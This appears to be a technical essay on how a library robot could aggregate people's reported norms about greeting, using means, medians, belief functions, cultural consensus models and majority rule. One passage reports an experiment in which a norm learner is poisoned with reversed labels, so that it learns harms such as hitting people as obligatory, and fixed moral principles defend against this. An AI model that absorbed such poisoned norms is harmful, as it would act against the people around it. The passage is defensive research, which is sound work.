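### Exaggerating to move the result

The day visitors can improve their result under the mean by exaggerating. If all 55 report +3 instead of +1, the mean rises from -0.35 to +0.75, and only 18 need to do so to make it positive. The students can't respond in the same way because they already report -3, the lowest score on the scale.

The staff can still shift the result, though. Their real view is 0, meaning they don't mind a greeting, and a mean of +0.75 is too friendly for them. All 15 therefore gain by reporting -3, which says a greeting is forbidden, and the mean falls to +0.30. Nobody then gains by changing their answer again, because the day visitors would like a higher result but are already at +3, and the staff and students would like a lower one but are already at -3. The result now depends only on how many people are on each side, 55 against 45, so strategic reporting has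 turned a rule meant to measure strength of opinion into something close to a headcount.

The midpoint is even easier to move. One report of +3 from a day visitor is enough to shift it from -1 to 0.

Day visitors gain nothing by lying under the median rule, because the median already matches their view. No one else gains by lying either. A student who wants a lower result is already below the median, so reporting a still lower number would not change it, and reporting a number above the median could only raise it. Even if all 45 students and staff reported -3, the median would stay at +1.

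Hervé Moulin generalised this in a 1980 paper, *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. The result applies when the options lie on a line and everyone has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin asked which rules based only on the favourite points treat everyone alike, never choose a point when everyone would prefer another, and give nobody a reason to misreport. For n people, these are exactly the rules that add n − 1 fixed points to the n reports and take the median of them all.

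A designer can use the fixed points to build in a bias openly. With the library's 100 respondents, there are 99 fixed points. If the designer puts 33 at -3, 33 at 0 and 33 at +3, the combined strength is positive only if at least 67 people report a positive strength, and negative only if at least 67 report a negative one. The library's actual reports would then give 0. The designer can therefore require a two-thirds majority before adopting any norm without giving respondents a reason to exaggerate.

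Moulin's single-peak condition excludes some plausible preferences. For example, someone might think the robot should either greet everyone warmly or say nothing, because a mumbled half-greeting is the worst option. That person's preferences have two peaks, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) is about combining reviewers' opinions on how a paper's scores on separate criteria should translate into an overall recommendation. Its version of the family has two powers, p and q, each ranging from 1 to ∞. Only p = q = 1, the member built on plain distances, satisfies all three of its conditions, which are consensus, efficiency and strategyproofness (safety against misreporting).

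Trimming the extreme reports before averaging is a common partial fix. The library's mean is -0.19 after dropping the ten lowest and ten highest reports, and +0.30 after dropping 25 from each end. Trimming limits the influence of a few exaggerators, but in this profile the lowest reports are honest answers from people trying to study, and some would be discarded because those people feel strongly.

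### Averaging over many norms at once

A robot needs norms about many behaviours, so each person's reports form a list of numbers rather than a single one. The library can easily extend the mean to these lists by averaging each behaviour separately. The median is harder to extend because there is no obvious middle when people differ on several behaviours at once.

Two versions of the median are in common use. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each behaviour separately. The geometric median is the list with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's lists. According to work summarised in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), the geometric median can reward misreporting. Each list pulls it with equal force, but the other lists may hold it more firmly in some directions than in others, so a person can sometimes bring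 it closer to their true list by reporting a different one that pulls at an angle.

Under the coordinate-wise median, no single person has a reason to lie, but groups can still gain by lying together. Suppose the library has three groups of equal size, and each wants a different form of welcome. One reports +3 for a spoken greeting, one +3 for a wave and one +3 for a lit sign, and each reports 0 for the other two. The median is 0 for all three forms, so the robot has no norm to welcome anyone. If everyone instead reported +1 for all three, the median would be +1 for each. The result would then be about 2.45 from each group's real view in straight-line distance, down from 3, so all three groups would benefit from the lie.

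Feffer and colleagues mainly study the mean, which *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had applied to Moral Machine data from 1,303,778 voters, who made 18,254,285 comparisons between accident outcomes. The method estimates how much weight each voter puts on features of an outcome and averages these weights over the population. A self-driving car would then use the averaged weights to score the possible outcomes and choose the one with the highest score.

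Feffer and colleagues studied this method in a simplified population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change any of their choices, so only the direction of the list of weights matters, and they give every report the same length. They measured how often the method picks the outcome the minority prefers when the two groups disagree about a random pair of outcomes.

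With honest reports, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' lists diverge. If the lists point in directions θ degrees apart and the average points φ degrees away from the majority's list, the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputes. A 30% minority wins about 28% of disputes when the lists are 60 degrees apart, 26% at 90 degrees and 13% at 150 degrees.

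Strategic reports are worse for the minority than honest ones. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its true view exactly. If the groups settle into a stable pair of reports, in which neither gains by changing, the majority wins every dispute. Such a pair exists unless the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed. For a 30% minority, it exists until the angle between the groups' true views reaches about 155 degrees, where 180 degrees is complete opposition.

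These findings apply only partly to the library. The model gives every report the same length, so the minority can't show that it cares more than the majority. In the library's single question, the students can show this, and their 30% is enough to pull the honest mean below zero. The strategic result also assumes that each group knows the other's size and can work out where the average is heading. People answering a survey about a library robot rarely know either, so the result is best treated as a worst case for ordinary surveys. It becomes more realistic if the library repeats the survey every year and publishes the results.

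The paper also considers two alternatives. The coordinate-wise median is stable in the model, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and following that person's views gives nobody a reason to lie and gives the minority its proportional share on average. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. For a library, the strength of that objection depends on how often the draw happens. A single draw gives a 30% chance that the robot never greets anyone again. If the draw were repeated each morning, students would get a silent hall on about 30% of days, which is closer to sharing the library.

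### Several agreements instead of one

If the reports fall into distinct clusters, any single average will be far from many of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the number of norms vary. Each participant has a tolerance, the largest difference from their own views that they will accept. The method links people whose views are within tolerance of each other. At every step, each person's position moves towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original view pulls it back, and links can form or break. People who remain connected end up with one agreement, and the rest form agreements of their own.

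The method was tested on a version of the Dutch energy consultation data with 876 participants, with tolerances based on the distances between pairs of participants. A tolerance at the first quartile of those distances produced 45 groups, one of them large and many with a single member. The median produced 8 groups, the third quartile produced 3, and the largest distance put everyone in one group. Among the 8 groups, one ranked the option of becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first, and another ranked it last.

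The researchers compared these agreements with Lera-Leri and colleagues' single compromise at p = 1 and p = ∞. The p = 1 compromise left some participants very far from the result. The p = ∞ compromise treated participants more evenly, but most were less satisfied than under the new method.

However, the comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, it scores satisfaction by squared distance, with larger penalties on the values a person cares about most, and the new method is designed to maximise exactly that score within each group. A median minimises the sum of plain distances and a midpoint minimises the largest distance, so neither would be expected to do well. A single compromise at p = 2 would have been a fairer baseline. Second, using more groups improves the fit almost automatically, since giving every participant a separate agreement would satisfy them all perfectly.

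In the library example, a tolerance of two steps would link the day visitors and staff, who are one step apart, and leave the students on their own. The visitors and staff would settle on about +0.79 and the students on -3. The sum of squared distances would fall from 313 under the single mean to 12.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas if the groups live in different places. Similarly, if the groups use the hall at different times, a robot could, for instance, greet people in the mornings, when day visitors come, and keep quiet in the evenings, when most students are there. That would not help when both groups are in the hall at once.

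## Treating each report as evidence about one shared norm

When day visitors and students are in the hall together, the robot needs one norm for both. One way to get it is to assume that every report is evidence about a single existing norm. Computer scientists, political theorists and anthropologists have developed methods that start from this assumption.

### Belief functions

Suppose a staff member tells the robot, "You don't have to greet people," and the robot trusts the remark at 0.8. The remark rules out the status "obligatory" but leaves "optional" and "forbidden" open. With ordinary probabilities, the robot would have to split the 0.8 between those two, although the remark gives no reason for any particular split. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the robot put 0.8 on the pair "optional or forbidden" and leave 0.2 on "any of the three", which means that it doesn't know.

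These amounts, called masses, always add up to one. The belief in a statement is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it. The plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it, which equals one minus the belief in its negation. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper ends of an interval.

| Statement about greeting | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0 | 0.2 |
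| Optional | 0 | 1 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| Optional or forbidden | 0.8 | 1 |

The interval [0, 1] for "forbidden" means that the robot has no evidence either way. If it had plenty of evidence, split evenly between "forbidden" and "not forbidden", the interval would be close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability of 0.5 could represent either situation.

Assigning mass to a set of statuses also suits evidence that is ambiguous about status. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) gives the example of a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor and notices that nobody objects. Throwing shells there might be optional or even obligatory, so the mass goes to the set containing both.

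### Updating by a weighted sum

Sarathy and colleagues built a norm learner on these intervals. It starts with [0, 1] for every norm and goes through the respondents one at a time. A yes to "is this permitted?" becomes [1, 1], a no becomes [0, 0] and a missing answer becomes [0, 1]. The learner then blends the old interval with the new one:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief from the new report

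It updates the plausibility in the same way. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to one, and the designer chooses them.

If p₂ is 1/t for the t-th report, all reports end up with equal weight and the result is a plain average. The third report, for example, gets a third of the weight, which leaves a third for each of the first two. If the robot asks all 100 people in the library whether it is allowed to greet visitors, and 70 say yes, the interval ends at [0.70, 0.70]. The initial ignorance disappears with the first answer, because that answer has a weight of 1. A weight of 1/(t + 1) would preserve some of the ignorance, as if one extra person had left the question blank. The interval would then be about [0.69, 0.70].

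If p₂ stays fixed, later reports count for more. When p₂ is 0.05, the latest report has a weight of 5%, the one before it 4.75%, and so on. If the 70 people who say yes come first and the 30 students who say no come last, the belief that greeting is permitted ends at about 0.21. If the students come first, it ends at about 0.97. A fixed p₂ makes sense when norms change over time, but in a stable library it favours the people the robot asked last.

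Sarathy and colleagues ran the learner on their survey answers, treating every respondent as equally reliable. For the library, the final interval was [0.63, 1.0] for reading, which everyone called permitted, and [0.27, 0.64] for talking, which 42% called permitted. Both intervals contain the survey share. The researchers say the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among the respondents, but both intervals are 0.37 wide. Under this update, a complete answer shrinks the interval by the same factor whether it is a yes or a no, so the width depends on how much evidence has arrived, while disagreement affects where the interval sits.

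This learner therefore keeps disagreement visible but, like the raw survey shares, it doesn't choose a norm.

The researchers also simulated a learner that was unsure whether it was in the library or in a boardroom, where everyone thinks talking is fine. Its final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], entirely above the true share of 42%. A robot could make a similar mistake in the library's hall if it mixed up reports about the front door with reports about the nearby desks.

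The learner can also use observations in place of answers. If someone is quiet in the library, it can count this as an endorsement of being quiet. People who spend more time in the library then get more weight, unless the designer limits how often each person counts.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used the same intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot they drove through ten places on a university campus. Pepper asked its human partner up to three yes-or-no questions at each place, and the first answer about a norm set its interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1]. One person's answer left Pepper with [0, 0] for talking loudly in the library, the strongest possible belief that it was not permitted.

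### Fusing testimony with Dempster's rule

Olson and Forbus's learner turns sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus" into norms and combines the evidence with Dempster's rule. They later rebuilt it on a set of axioms, which describe how a newcomer should learn a population's norms from testimony:

- Agreement between speakers strengthens a claim.
- The order in which the learner hears the testimony makes no difference.
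- The way the learner groups the testimony makes no difference.
- Going over the same remark twice adds nothing.
- No speaker's testimony can wipe out another's.
- The learner never accepts two incompatible statuses for the same behaviour.

The weighted sum with a fixed weight breaks the axiom about order, as the library example shows.

Each piece of testimony also needs a reliability, the chance that it expresses the speaker's real view. Olson and Forbus suggest that listeners estimate this by asking how often they would speak their own mind in the same situation, but concede that a robot has no such experience to draw on.

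In their example, a traveller visits an island and wants to know whether people there must wear shoes in public. Mary, a friend who lives there, says they don't have to. The traveller rates her report 0.9 reliable, which puts a mass of 0.9 on "optional or forbidden" and 0.1 on "any status". Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on their shoes. Because he is under pressure, the traveller rates his remark only 0.3 reliable, which puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and 0.7 on "any status". Dempster's rule multiplies each of Mary's masses by each of Demarcus's and assigns each product to the statuses that the two sets share.

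| | Mary: needn't wear them (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: must wear them (0.3) | Contradiction, 0.27 | Must, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: no information (0.7) | Needn't, 0.63 | No information, 0.07 |

The rule then discards the 0.27 and divides the other masses by 0.73 so they add up to one again. The belief that people needn't wear shoes becomes 0.63/0.73, or about 0.863, and its plausibility becomes about 0.959. The learner accepts a norm when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.911, so the learner accepts that people needn't wear shoes, and the traveller can go barefoot.

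Olson and Forbus call the 0.9 cut-off arbitrary, and describe lower values as more gullible and higher ones as more sceptical. But they prove that any cut-off above 0.5 prevents contradictions about one behaviour. If the midpoint for "obligatory" is above 0.5, the belief in "obligatory" must exceed the belief in "not obligatory", which is at least as large as the belief in "forbidden" because anything forbidden is not obligatory. By the same argument, if the midpoint for "forbidden" is above 0.5, the belief in "forbidden" must exceed the belief in "obligatory". The two midpoints therefore can't both be above 0.5.

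Dempster's rule on its own breaks the axiom that no speaker can completely override another. If the traveller trusted Mary completely, her mass on "any status" would be zero, so every product that supports "must" would also be zero and Demarcus's remark would have no effect. Olson and Forbus fix this by always reserving some doubt, 0.1 by default, so a reliability of 1 becomes 0.9.

The same fix helps with a well-known objection that Lotfi Zadeh raised in 1984, adapted here to the library example. Suppose one person is 99% sure that the robot must greet, another is 99% sure that it must not, and each gives the remaining 1% to greeting being optional. Dempster's rule then gives "optional" a belief of 1, because it is the only status that both leave open, although both people think it very unlikely. With the reserved doubt, the belief is about 0.47 for "must", 0.47 for "must not" and 0.01 for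 "optional".

### What Dempster's rule does to a divided population

Suppose n₁ people report one status and n₂ people report an incompatible one, and every report has reliability r. Fusing the n₁ reports leaves a mass of (1 − r)^n₁ on "any status", since the only product that supports nothing is the one in which every report is unreliable. The rest goes on the first status. The same holds for the other side. After combining the two sides and throwing away the contradictions, the odds of the first status against the second are

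((1 − r)^−n₁ − 1) / ((1 − r)^−n₂ − 1) ≈ (1 − r)^−(n₁ − n₂).

The approximation is very close once each side has more than a handful of people. The odds depend on the size of the lead, not the size of the population. The table uses a reliability of 0.3, the value Demarcus got for shouting under pressure.

| Reports for and against | Share in favour | Belief in the majority's status |
|---|---|---|
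| 52 to 48 | 52% | 0.81 |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 0.97 |
| 510 to 490 | 51% | above 0.999 |
| 500,004 to 499,996 | 50.0004% | 0.95 |

A lead of seven reports is enough to pass the 0.9 cut-off, whether in a library or a city of a million people. If every report had a reliability of 0.9, a lead of one would be enough.

The result for the library depends on what a day visitor's +1 means. If it means that the robot should greet, all 55 reports count as "obligatory", and the belief in "obligatory" is 0.9999. If it means only that greeting is permissible, the day visitors' reports support "obligatory or optional", and the 15 staff reports of "neither" bring the belief in "optional" to about 0.995. The day visitors therefore have a reason to overstate a mild preference as a duty. In either case, the belief in the students' view that greeting is forbidden is close to zero.

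Reliability could reflect some of the students' strength of feeling, but only crudely. Each report with reliability r effectively adds −ln(1 − r) points to its side, and the odds favoring the side with more points grow exponentially with its lead. With every report at 0.3, the belief that greeting is forbidden is close to zero. Raising only the students' reports to 0.6, because firm views seem more sincere, would push it above 0.999. Whoever sets the reliabilities therefore decides the norm, and the belief will look almost certain either way.

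These extreme beliefs come from assuming that there is one norm and that people learn about it independently. Suppose 30% of people know the norm and the rest pick one of two answers at random. About 65% should then report the right answer, so 1,000 people should split roughly 650 to 350. A split of 510 to 490 would be practically impossible, so if we saw one, it would be sensible to conclude that the assumption is wrong and the population has two norms, or none. Dempster's rule has no step for reaching this conclusion and treats the 490 reports as errors outweighed by the other 510.

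Olson and Forbus treat testimony as evidence by assuming that a belief of one member is a belief of the group, so they infer what the islanders believe from what Mary believes. This shortcut is reasonable when the group mostly agrees, but it goes wrong when the group is divided, because Mary and Demarcus may both be reporting their views accurately. Olson and Forbus intend the theory to describe what a population believes, for instance to predict how people will behave, and they warn against using it to guide an AI system's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

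The rule also favours people who speak often. The repetition axiom stops the learner from counting one remark twice, but a similar remark from the same person on another day still counts. In an evenly split library, one visitor who came back seven more times to repeat their view to the robot would move the belief from about 0.5 to 0.92. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that a single person could flood the learner with testimony, and they plan to consider counting only each person's most recent testimony.

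The share of people on each side is a better warning of disagreement than the mass that Dempster's rule discards. According to *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017), the rule suits independent, reliable sources that don't conflict much, and its division step hides the conflict. The discarded mass, or total conflict, grows so fast with the number of reports that it is a poor measure of how divided people are. At a reliability of 0.3, a 95 to 5 split among 100 people already gives a conflict of 0.83.

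*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) proposes a rule for combining many sources that keeps the conflict between them as an indicator. The rule assumes that most sources are reliable and that a source is more reliable the more it has in common with the others. These assumptions help with faulty sensors, but in the library they would count against the students, as would screening respondents by agreement.

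### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is a much older argument for trusting a majority because it is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its setting as a majority vote between two options, with simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the basic version, one option is correct, and every voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches one.

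If each person is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann) points out that the theorem assumes one alternative is objectively correct. The theorem therefore gives no reason to follow the majority on the claims reading, although doing so may still be fair.

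Even if we treat reports as evidence about one shared norm, they may not be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and use assumptions they consider defensible to prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. In the library, most day visitors might have read the same leaflet about the friendly new robot, which would make their 55 reports closer to one report from whoever wrote the leaflet.

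Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it is also hard to justify both assumptions about voters at once, namely that they judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters who share an influence are independent only once that influence is held fixed. But if the influence is misleading, voters exposed to it may be wrong more often than right. If the people reporting a norm have all read the same leaflet, a designer can make independence plausible by holding the leaflet fixed, but can't then assume that its readers are more likely to be right than wrong about the norm.

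### Scoring informants by agreement

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask several people about a culture and get different answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory to estimate the correct answers and each informant's knowledge at the same time. The theory assumes that every question has one answer that applies to all informants, that informants answer independently of one another, and that an informant's competence, the probability of knowing the answer, is the same on every question. It also assumes that informants who don't know an answer guess at random.

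If two informants have competences D₁ and D₂ and each question has L possible answers, they match on a question with probability

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and otherwise they match only by luck. The researcher can count how often they match and solve for D₁D₂. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three informants give three equations with three unknowns, and larger groups give more equations than unknowns. A statistical method called factor analysis then finds the competences that fit best. Finally, the researcher combines everyone's answers to each question, giving more weight to more competent informants. If one informant with competence 0.8 says yes and another with competence 0.2 says no, the probability that yes is correct is 0.86.

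The method works well when the answers are facts. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a test of 40 true-or-false questions and estimated each student's competence without using the answer key. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real scores, and the method got all but one of the answers right. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, it got 37 of the 40 right.

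The theory also has a check that Dempster's rule lacks. If everyone shares one culture, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and nobody's competence should be negative. In urban Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the next 8%, which fits a shared culture. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competence scores. The 12 people with positive scores didn't form a single culture either. Romney and colleagues did not estimate an answer key for hot and cold medicine because they concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about it.

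If the first factor is at least three times as large as the second, later studies usually treat this as a sign of one culture. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied this rule to 392 respondents, and *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* also used it.

A library couldn't run the check on the greeting question alone. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that cultural consensus models need several questions. Suppose the library asks yes-or-no questions about 20 behaviours. For simplicity, this example leaves out the staff and assumes that everyone within a group answers alike. If the day visitors and students agree on 12 of the 20, the first factor is about 2.1 times as large as the second, and the check finds no single culture. If they agree on 16, it is about 4.6 times as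 large and the check is passed, even if greeting is one of the four behaviours they disagree on.

The day visitors would then have a competence of about 0.96 and the students about 0.80, so a day visitor's answer about greeting would carry roughly 1.8 times the weight of a student's. The students score lower only because there are fewer of them. If there were 55 students and 30 day visitors, the scores would be reversed. So on a contested question, people who answer like most others have both more votes and more weight per vote.

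Simulated panels can also pass the three-to-one check while disagreeing. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had a language model play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral scenarios. Every panel passed, usually by a wide margin, although in one country the four disagreed on about a third of the scenarios.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, found further evidence that competence can mean closeness to the majority. They pooled the answers of ten language models with those of World Values Survey participants from ten countries. In some domains, such as ethical values, some models had higher competence than the human average. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this reflects agreement with the most common answers, not better cultural knowledge.

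Newer versions allow for several cultures at once. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) builds on a model in which each respondent follows one of several sets of answers. The method estimates the sets, who follows which, and each person's rating habits, so it can separate some of those habits from real differences in view. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) let the data determine the number of cultures. They found four in a survey of 2,105 US adults with 62 questions about AI, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members.

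A method like this would probably find that the library has one culture that welcomes greetings and one that forbids them. This is more useful than a belief of 0.9999, but the library would still have to choose what the robot does when people from both cultures are present. The builders of RobotEQ avoided this choice by using majority labels. According to *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025), so did the builders of other well-known norm collections, including Social Chemistry 101 and NormAd.

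### When most of the evidence is false

A learner that trusts testimony will learn terrible norms if enough people teach them. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested a safeguard against this. They collected 133 descriptions of bad or improper actions from studies of moral development and reversed all the labels, so that hitting people, talking back to teachers and eating with your fingers became obligatory. Removing duplicates left 34 moral items and 75 conventional ones.

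They trained two versions of the learner on the reversed labels. One relied on testimony alone. The other also had five fixed principles. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. This version checks a new norm against the principles before accepting it. If someone teaches it that kicking a dog is good, it looks up that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, and it rejects the lesson however many people repeat it.

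| Items evaluated as intended | Testimony alone | With fixed principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, from a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral, from the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

For conventions, the intended result was to adopt the reversed norm, since a visitor to a society where people eat with their fingers should do so too. The one failure occurred because the database linked talking back to a teacher with harm.

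Prohibitions worked much better than duties because they pass down from general actions to specific ones. If harming is forbidden, so is every way of harming. A duty to help doesn't make every way of helping a duty, so the learner couldn't infer from it that people should share.

The test somewhat favoured the method. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus relabelled it to fit the principles, and they added missing concepts to the database by hand. But the testimony-only version got every moral item wrong when all the evidence was reversed, and that result doesn't depend on these choices.

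A greeting in a library looks like a convention, so under the fixed principles testimony would normally settle the matter, and the robot would greet people despite the students' reports. That would change if someone recorded in the database that frequent greetings hinder access to a resource, in this case a quiet place to study. The robot would then stay silent however many day visitors asked to be greeted.

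## Local majority

Even if the library accepts that its visitors hold two different norms about greetings, it still needs one decision for the entrance hall. The simplest way to make that decision is local majority, which means asking the members of a chosen place or community and adopting whatever more than half of them report. In the library, 55 of 100 people report that a greeting would be good, so the robot greets visitors.

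Local majority uses the direction of each report but not its strength, so the students' -3 has the same effect as a -1. The mean of the same reports was -0.35, a mild norm against greeting.

Local majority is hard to manipulate on a single yes-or-no question because it ignores the strength of each report. Eighteen day visitors could turn the mean positive by exaggerating, but under local majority a day visitor who writes +3 instead of +1 still adds one to the count. Anyone who reports the opposite of their real view only helps the other side.

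The library also has to decide how to count the staff, who want neither. Suppose six day visitors lost interest and reported 0, leaving 49 people in favour of the greeting, 30 against and 21 neutral. A rule that requires support from more than half of all respondents would yield no norm, and the robot would stay silent by default. A rule that only compares supporters with opponents would favour the greeting 49 to 30, and the robot would greet.

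### May's theorem

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem about choices between two options, which May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. In the set-up, which Hansen (2009) summarises under the same title, each person reports +1 (greet), -1 (don't greet) or 0 (no view). The group's result is also +1, -1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May imposed four conditions:

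- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of reports.
- *Anonymity*: the rule treats respondents alike, so only the numbers on each side matter.
- *Neutrality*: neither option has a built-in advantage, so if everyone reversed their report, the result would reverse too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the result is a tie and one student drops their objection, the robot greets. If greeting is already winning, it keeps winning.

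Only simple majority rule, which compares supporters with opponents, meets all four conditions. Suppose 30 people favour the greeting, 30 oppose it and 40 have no view. If everyone reversed their report, each side would still have 30 people, so anonymity requires the same result. But neutrality requires the opposite result, so the result must be a tie. Now suppose 25 of the neutral people switch to favouring the greeting, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first switch breaks the tie in favour of the greeting, and the other 24 can't undo that. This gives the library's profile of 55 for, 30 against and 15 neutral, so the robot must greet.

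A rule that requires more than half of all respondents to agree fails positive responsiveness. With 45 people for, 30 against and 25 neutral, it gives no norm, and one more supporter would not change that.

Neutrality is debatable for a robot. Because a greeting interrupts people, a library might reasonably want more support for having the robot greet them than for having it stay silent. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, accept that some of May's conditions may have to be relaxed when there is a good reason to treat the options differently, as in some jury decisions.

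May's set-up also leaves out the strength of each report. On the library's scale from -3 to +3, the mean satisfies natural versions of the same four conditions, and it comes out against the greeting. So the theorem singles out majority rule only among rules that use just the direction of each report, and it gives the library no reason to discard the strengths it has already collected.

The utilitarian argument for majority rule has a similar limit, since it typically assumes that everyone gains or loses the same amount (Wodak 2024, *Which Majority Should Rule?*). If the library's strengths measure people's gains and losses, the day visitors gain 55 from the greeting and the students lose 90.

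### When there are three possible answers

Suppose the library instead asks people for the deontic status of greeting, and 40% answer that it is forbidden, 35% that it is optional and 25% that it is obligatory. No status has a majority, since 60% of people reject "forbidden", 65% reject "optional" and 75% reject "obligatory".

Goodin and List extend May's theorem to votes in which each person picks one of several options. Only plurality rule, which chooses the option with the most votes, meets their generalised versions of May's conditions. Here that option is "forbidden", with 40%. They defend plurality rule only where single votes are all the information there is, and they agree that collecting more information would often be better.

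Single votes don't record second choices. In the example, people who think the robot must greet would presumably rather let it greet than forbid it to. If so, "optional" would beat "forbidden" by 60 to 40 in a direct contest. Plurality rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views, since the 25% who want an obligation could report "optional" and get that norm adopted with 60% of the votes.

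The library can avoid this by asking two yes-or-no questions and taking the majority on each.

| Question | Forbidden (40%) | Optional (35%) | Obligatory (25%) | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is greeting permissible? | No | Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Is greeting not obligatory? | Yes | Yes | No | 75% |

A behaviour that is permissible but not obligatory is optional, so the robot may greet or not, although only 35% of people said greeting was optional.

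The majority views on whether an action is permissible and whether it is obligatory can't contradict each other. A contradiction would need one majority for "not permissible" and another for "obligatory". Any two majorities of the same people share at least one member, who would have to hold both views. Majorities on other linked norms can be inconsistent.

The method works because the three statuses have an order, with "optional" in the middle. Each question splits that order at one point, and each person's status puts them on one side, so the majority answers together give the median status. For example, if 100 people line up from forbidden to obligatory, and the first 40 say forbidden and the next 35 say optional, the two people in the middle say optional. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that, with an odd number of people, the median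 is the only value that one majority judges not too high and another judges not too low. Plurality rule ignores the order, so it can't treat "optional" as a compromise.

The drawback is that the method favours "optional", which wins whenever neither "forbidden" nor "obligatory" gets more than half of the reports. If 49 people said forbidden, 49 obligatory and two optional, the result would be optional, even though 98 people think that is wrong. Whoever programs the robot would then decide whether it greets people, because an optional norm allows it to greet everyone or no one.

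In the library's real profile, the robot must greet if the day visitors' +1 counts as "obligatory" (55 people), but it may greet but doesn't have to if their +1 counts as "optional" (70 people, including the staff).

### Who draws the boundary

Suppose the library has three branches, each with 100 respondents.

| Branch | For greeting | Against | Local majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 51 | 49 | Greet |
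| South | 51 | 49 | Greet |
| Central | 10 | 90 | Stay silent |
| All three | 112 | 188 | Stay silent |

If the robot in each branch follows that branch's majority, 192 people get the norm they want (51 + 51 + 90). A single norm of silence would satisfy 188. A good argument for keeping norms local is that they never satisfy fewer people than a single norm chosen by overall majority, because each branch picks whichever norm more of its own people want.

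Following the majority of branches causes a problem if the branches have to share one norm, perhaps because the robots run the same software. Two of the three branches want greetings, so every robot greets visitors, against the wishes of 188 of the 300 people. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, call this the compound majority paradox or the referendum paradox, and say it has occurred in American, British and French elections.

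The result can change when voters move between districts, even if nobody changes their vote. Wodak gives an example with 55 voters in five districts of 11, where 37 voters support Blue and 18 support Red. Blue wins three districts in one arrangement, but if one Blue voter and one Red voter swap districts, Red wins three districts by 6 to 5 each and so wins the election. In a large election, just over a quarter of the votes can be enough to win, because a side needs only a bare majority of the votes in a bare majority of the districts. In Australia, five of 45 federal referendums won more than half of the votes but failed because they did not win in most of the states.

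Wodak argues that the usual reasons for majority rule, including anonymity, favour counting everyone together. That seems right for a norm that applies to all three branches, but it leaves open whether the branches should share a norm.

A vote can't settle who gets to vote, because someone must first decide who may take part in it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, divides the problem into three questions: where the decision applies (its domain), who takes part (its constituency) and which issues it covers (its scope). Ideally, the three fit together, so that the same people make the decisions and live with them. The robot's voice carries to the students' desks, so a survey of people walking through the front door has too small a constituency for its domain.

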